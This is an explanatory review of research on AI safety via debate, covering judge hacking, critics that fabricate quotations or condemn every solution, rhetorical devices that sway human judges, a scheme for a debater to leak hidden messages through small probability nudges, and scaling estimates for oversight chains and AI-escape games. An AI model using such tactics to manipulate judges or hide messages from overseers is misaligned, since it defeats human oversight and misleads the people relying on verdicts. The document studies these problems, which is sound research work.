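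Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the debaters. But a word limit also restrains an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice soon hacked this weaker judge. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and a critique. Adding Alice's reply did not help the normal judge.

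The arguments got worse with the weaker judge. Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claim that she had misread the problem, and Alice learned to reply in bold type and capitals. Her solutions still stayed accurate.

A further experiment tested what limits the critic, Bob. He learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. A critic may be able to identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, especially when checking some solutions requires working them out from scratch.

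### A critic who condemns everything

Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. One format had a solution and a critique, and the other added a reply and then a final statement from the critic. Both formats led to more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers.

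In the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, so the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic also learned to call a solution correct in its first statement and denounce it in its final statement, when the other side could no longer reply.

Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones, and 80% of solutions are right. Only 27% of its verdicts are then correct:

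0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.272

But a right solution is still 6 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so training favours right solutions. Alice's tricks in the DeepMind baseline were more damaging because they led the judge to approve wrong answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, however, right and wrong solutions would get the same result, and training could no longer favour the right ones.

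Wells and colleagues blame their rules for rewarding the critic only when the judge rejects a solution and for letting the critic speak last. The main DeepMind format had the same two features, so they can't fully explain why its judge held up better. That judge was more capable, and its critics were limited to 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the other study used easier problems, most of which Qwen3-30B could already solve. They think this is why the study's researchers restricted the model's reasoning.

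When Wells and colleagues used a second copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, the critic's tactics affected it more slowly and mildly. But the judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly, so debate had no clear advantage over the other training methods. They present the results as preliminary. The main comparison used one random seed, and they had spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for the baseline.

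### Does the critic need training?

Debate is supposed to work because the critic improves along with the debater it opposes. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tested whether this joint improvement matters. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored the results, and the researchers imitated training by favouring whatever scored well, without updating any model.

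The method, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance of keeping the one ranked *r* is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, a single random draw is the top one 2% of the time, while the best of ten draws is the top one about 18% of the time. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, puts more pressure on the judge.

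On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop. Favouring the critic's most persuasive arguments made no measurable difference on programs, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a reply to the critic helped on programs and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions.

In preliminary experiments at DeepMind, by contrast, training on debates with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic. One possible reason for the difference is that best-of-*n* can only choose among answers that a model already gives, while reinforcement learning can train the model to use a tactic on many questions even if it almost never used that tactic at first. An untrained critic may therefore work until Alice learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that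 training the critic might start to help with harder questions or more pressure on the proposer.

A critic may help the judge in a different way than debate theory describes. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits the 2018 pixel game and varies how strongly the players optimise. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the player grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate barely beat averaging the judge's answers over random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mainly by preventing the other player from hacking the judge, much less by finding decisive evidence. When the judge was trained too, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

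### Rhetoric and human judges

People can also be swayed by how an argument is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Each person read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device aimed at a known bias in human judgement, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

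The devices shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the difference between two probabilities:

shift = ½[P(choose A, if A uses the device) − P(choose A, if B uses it)]

In an evenly matched debate, the side using a device would win about 59% of the time. That advantage of about 9 points is comparable to the human judges' entire advantage over chance in the study by Carro and colleagues, which was 7.6 points at the end of their debates.

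A device helps a true accusation as much as a false one, so its effects might cancel if both debaters used it. Both could learn it in self-play, but the study tested it with only one side at a time. The estimated effects of the four types of device ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

The average effect may also be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which the device had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. But the debaters were following instructions, and models trained on human verdicts might find more effective devices or combine several.

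People who notice the device may be less swayed by it. Those who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified it, and they did so after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The order was fixed for each of only four stories, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were easier, not because of speaking order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest testing whether directing judges to physical evidence would help, since this comparison can't show that focusing on it caused the better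 verdicts.

### Measuring the judge's errors and using a jury

Debate rules can be designed to tolerate a flawed judge's errors once those errors have been measured. UK AISI's proposal to let Bob overrule a small fraction of judgements requires an estimate of how often the judge is wrong. A reply on the post suggests giving some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, then comparing their answers with the judge's. These questions should come from debates between trained models, not from everyday use.

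Another response is to use a diverse jury. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that such a jury might reduce this risk. Diversity matters because a majority vote can't correct errors that most jurors share. The DeepMind judge's eight votes had this weakness because they all came from one model.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI judges, telling some to hold a true general view and others a false one. Increasing the jury from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, and those in the majority 5.1%, so the discussion mostly moved judges toward agreement.

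Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on panels of copies of one model, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this drop could be due to chance. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so we can't tell whether the gain came from using different models.

Giving more weight to confident members worked best for human juries, and judges were more often right when they were confident. Across the human debate experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those in which the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These high-confidence verdicts made up 27.6% of the total.

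None of these juries faced debaters trained to win their votes. If a jury gives confident members more weight, training against it would reward a debater for making mistaken jurors more confident, as well as for changing jurors' minds.

### Steering a judge who reaches the right verdict

Even a judge whose verdicts are always right can form a biased view of something else. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge is safe, and several true arguments could settle the question. The winner could choose the one that makes a particular contractor look careless. The judge would then reach the right verdict about the bridge but also come to distrust the contractor.

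Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe this kind of influence mathematically. The debater has a task score Φ, such as its chance of winning, and a hidden aim Ψ. It tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the weight it gives the hidden aim. If many strategies give it an acceptable chance of winning, it can choose whichever best serves the hidden aim.

They apply this to doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step. If Bob disputes one, the judge rules against Alice only if her probability differs from the sampled human judgements by at least 1/(4*d*), where *d* is about 150*K* and *K* measures how far small errors can spread. Even with *K* = 1, the threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so Alice has some leeway.

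Alice could use that leeway to send a message about a question that isn't under debate. For example, she might nudge her figures up if the answer to that question is "yes" and down if it is "no". The information in each nudge is proportional to the square of its size, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. With nudges a tenth the size, she would need about a hundred times as many steps to reveal the same amount.

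Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals about the hidden question, whether or not the judge notices. They show that accurate reports and correct verdicts don't rule out this kind of communication, but not how much it would influence a real person. As a partial remedy, they propose that the opponent check Alice's figures from several rounds together. This makes small deviations in the same direction easier to detect, but the extra checks give the judge more work.

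## What happens if judging becomes as hard as answering?

Debate is useful to a judge who has enough time to make a decisive check but not enough to find the answer alone. If finding the answer takes 1,000 hours and the check takes one, debate can help any judge who has at least one hour but fewer than 1,000. If the check takes 900 hours, debate can help only judges who have at least 900 hours but fewer than 1,000. As the time needed for the check approaches the time needed to find the answer, almost every judge has either enough time to find the answer alone or too little to make the check.

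### Accuracy at and below chance

If half of all claims are true and a critic names one step for the judge to check, the judge's accuracy is ½ + (*s* − *f*)/2, where *s* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical judges. Its last two columns show how often Alice, who defends the claim, persuades each judge.

| Judge | *s* | *f* | Accuracy | Alice wins with a true claim | Alice wins with a false claim |
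|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer the question alone | 0.97 | 0.05 | 96% | 95% | 3% |
| Can neither answer nor check | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Favours the false side | 0.45 | 0.60 | 42.5% | 40% | 55% |

Suppose the judge in the top row would be right 95% of the time without a debate. A debate could then add at most five points, and this one adds only one. But if a persuasive critic raised the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.12, accuracy would fall to 92.5%, which is lower than the judge would achieve alone. Debate might still save the judge time, since confirming a named error can be quicker than solving the whole problem.

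The judge in the middle row upholds 60% of objections whether or not they are real. Other factors then decide each debate, such as which side writes more fluently, which speaks last, or which conclusion the judge already liked. If these factors favor the true and false sides equally often, the judge's accuracy is 50% and Alice has no reason to prefer true claims.

They may not fall equally. An accurate answer often needs qualifications, while a liar can choose whichever false answer sounds best. In the bottom row, Alice wins more often with false claims than with true ones. If 90% of her claims are true at first, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of claim by its win rate, false claims would outnumber true ones after seven rounds. A majority vote of five such judges would be less accurate than a single judge, and would be right only about 36% of the time if their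 errors were independent.

Most judges can check some disputes and not others. Let *g* be the share of debates in which the judge can check the decisive point and so gets the answer right. In the rest, the judge picks the more appealing side, which is the true one with probability *b*. Then

accuracy = g + (1 − g)b

If the true side is the more appealing one only 40% of the time, the judge has to be able to check more than one debate in six to beat a coin flip. A judge who can check only one in ten will be right 46% of the time.

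Real judges can fall below 50% accuracy. The time-pressed raters in one of the RLHF experiments did, and so did people who started with a false view of an unfamiliar technology, even after a debate about it.

### Claims with nothing short to check

Suppose an AI system proposes new control software for a power grid and says the software has no hidden dangers. If there is a danger, a critic can name it, such as a blackout on hot evenings when demand is high. Operators who can simulate a hot evening can easily check this. But if the blackout depends on how thousands of customers would respond to a price change, the operators have to forecast that response, which may be most of the work of assessing the proposal.

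Whether a research direction is promising is even harder to check, because there is usually no short proof either way. A critic can sometimes point to a fatal mistake, such as an experiment with no control group. More often, the two sides disagree about how likely a method is to work and how much the result would matter. Doing the research would resolve some of these disagreements, but the judge has to decide whether to fund it beforehand.

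When the question is a value judgement, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, debaters can correct the judge's factual mistakes and show her that two of her opinions conflict. Any disagreement that remains after that may be about values. Two well-informed judges could then reach different verdicts, and nobody could say which was accurate without first settling the moral question.

Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research, subjective value judgements and summaries of long documents among the tasks that most need methods like debate. They tested debate on mathematics because they needed known answers to measure reward hacking. They point out that if a task already had an answer key, developers would train on the key and wouldn't need a judge.

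Even in mathematics, checking a final answer may require deriving it again. The judge in the experiments had to decide whether Alice's answer was right, regardless of the quality of her reasoning. A faulty step was therefore only a clue that the answer was wrong, and the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals, and gives an idea of how hard such judgements are. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

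Before these discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about.

For a test with clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none was statistically distinguishable from guessing.

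All of these judges worked without a debate. Their low scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but a critic can help only by knowing something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the strongest model picks the experts' choice 60% of the time, copies of that model may not be much use as critics. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked about more debate between agents, which would test this directly.

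The models' mistakes also suggest what decides a verdict when a judge can't assess the substance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, although they had been advised not to focus on that. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove 42% of their predictions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. A debater trained against such a judge could learn to win by echoing the wording of the question.

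*TASTE* measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify, even though people often disagree. If a debate persuaded a judge to choose a better proposal that the researchers had underrated, *TASTE* would score that choice as a mistake.

The people and the models might both do better with more effort. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. The 60% and 77% figures are therefore estimates of quick judgement, and nobody knows how much either would rise after a week of work.

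### When debaters become more capable than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as this gap grows. They gave each model an Elo rating for its general ability, and separate ratings for how well it oversaw other models and how well it defeated oversight in four games. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E*_G and its opponent's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

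1 / [1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)]

The overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding when the ratings are equal, 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and 9% when it is 400 points lower.

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. A large gap in general ability between debater and judge could therefore produce a smaller gap in the debate. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, more capable judges did little better than less capable ones.

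The researchers then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, up to the target model. Adding links narrows the capability gap at each one, but oversight has to succeed at every link. For example, if three links each succeed 80% of the time independently, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success with the best number of links, for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

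| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden malicious behaviour in programs | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These chances fall further for stronger targets. The debate figure is the chance that the whole chain succeeds, so its closeness to 50% doesn't mean the judge was nearly guessing. Even so, a safety method that failed nearly half the time would be alarming, and debate was the best of the four by a wide margin.

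The estimate assumes that trends in current models will continue. Engels and colleagues also set aside two problems that could make debate worse. Capable debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and they might be better at arguing for some positions whether or not those positions are true. The second problem could lower a judge's accuracy below 50% if the judge can't check the arguments.

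### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, debated Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They took turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener held his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed.

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and that Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can achieve, so better debate rules wouldn't be enough to refute it. Someone would also have to establish that the rules worked, and AI developers would have to adopt them in time.

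Irving disagrees without being confident in existing methods. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. Nobody can yet prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system. He thinks the AI companies' mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring could succeed, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. He also said that now is the right time to slow down.

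One of his reasons for doubt is that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, and even a superintelligent debater might be unable to find the flaw in one. In a comment online, Irving added that most oversight experiments since 2020 have been too small or otherwise weak to detect this problem. If he is right, recent experiments that haven't run into it offer little reassurance.

Irving also expects a sharp change when models pass human ability, because all the evidence so far comes from systems below that level. His new organisation, Resolution, looks for obstacles in advance, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce them. He hopes to tell developers which methods fail when they meet a given obstacle and which still work. This plan depends on the small experiments resembling future systems in the ways that matter, which nobody can fully check until those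 systems exist.

### Breaking the question into parts

Splitting a hard question into easier ones can help the judge. A debater might divide the claim that a project is promising into claims that the method is feasible, that the experiment has proper controls and that the result would be important. A judge can check the controls by reading the plan, but judging the result's importance may be as hard as judging the original claim. In *TASTE*, researchers scored each proposal's aims and methods separately, and they still often disagreed on the overall scores.

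A single part that nobody can check may be enough to spoil a debate, because the opponent chooses which part to dispute. Suppose the judge detects 95% of real errors in the checkable parts but can only guess about the remaining part, where it upholds half of all objections. When the claim is true, a dishonest Bob objects to that part and wins half the time. If false claims always contained an error in a checkable part, overall accuracy would be

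½ + (0.95 − 0.5)/2 = 72.5%

A dishonest Alice would put the error in the part that the judge can't check. The hit rate would then fall to 0.5 as well, and accuracy to 50%. Splitting the question this way would still help the judge catch honest mistakes, which could be anywhere, but not a liar who knows which parts the judge can't check.

Splitting also takes work, because the number of checks needed can multiply with every level. If human judgement is treated as a black box, no rules can do much better. In his comments, Irving requires the arguments to be stable and compact, and requires Alice to know how to answer the claims they contain. He considers the last requirement essential because a mathematician could otherwise rewrite almost any problem so that evidence for the answer seemed to appear in many independent places. The argument would look stable, but Alice might be unable to work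 out what the evidence showed.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models also lose accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. If he is right, today's debaters can't reliably carry out a method that needs twenty rounds of splitting, although a stronger system might.

### Accepting only answers with support

A judge can instead refuse any answer that doesn't come with evidence it can check. Christiano advises sending back a hard-to-check answer and asking for one that is easier to check, which works well when many answers would be acceptable. For example, an operator who can't assess a permanent change to a power grid could ask for a change that is easy to reverse, or for a trial in one town.

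A judge that rejects every answer whose support it can't check avoids accepting wrong answers, but it can also reject right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the judge can check the support for only 30 of those. If it accepts those 30 and rejects the rest, every answer it accepts is right. But it also rejects 50 right answers, so only half of its 100 verdicts are correct.

In training, those 50 right answers get no more reward than the 20 wrong ones. The model would learn to give answers that are easy to support, which might mean proposing research with quick, measurable results over research that matters more. Refusing an answer isn't always safe either. A doctor choosing between two emergency treatments can't wait for a short proof that one is better, because doing nothing could also harm the patient.

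### Improving the judge

The remaining option is to make the judge more capable, for example by giving it more time to reason. On *TASTE*, Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. But it was the only model that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve judges.

Better human judgement also takes more work. The researchers' 68% agreement required discussion in pairs and covered only their most confident judgements, 65 of 353 comparisons (18%). A supervisor who kept only judgements like these would have none for most proposals.

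Developers could also teach the judge with examples of expert decisions. Baig and colleagues found that such examples helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge that learns those rules may predict the researcher's next score without getting better at recognising good research.

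Training a judge on checkable questions and then using it on uncheckable ones has a similar risk. Irving recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind model, was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models may apply what they learned to new tasks more reliably, but Irving thinks developers shouldn't rely on this as much as they do.

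A better judge may also need debate less, as Elasky and colleagues found when they replaced their weaker judge with a copy of the debating model. If the new judge is an AI system, its developers also need a way to know whether it judges honestly, so the original problem now applies to the judge.

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than regular reward model updates to keep up with more capable models, because the critic improves along with the model it criticises. But a better critic helps only while the judge can still check its claims. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
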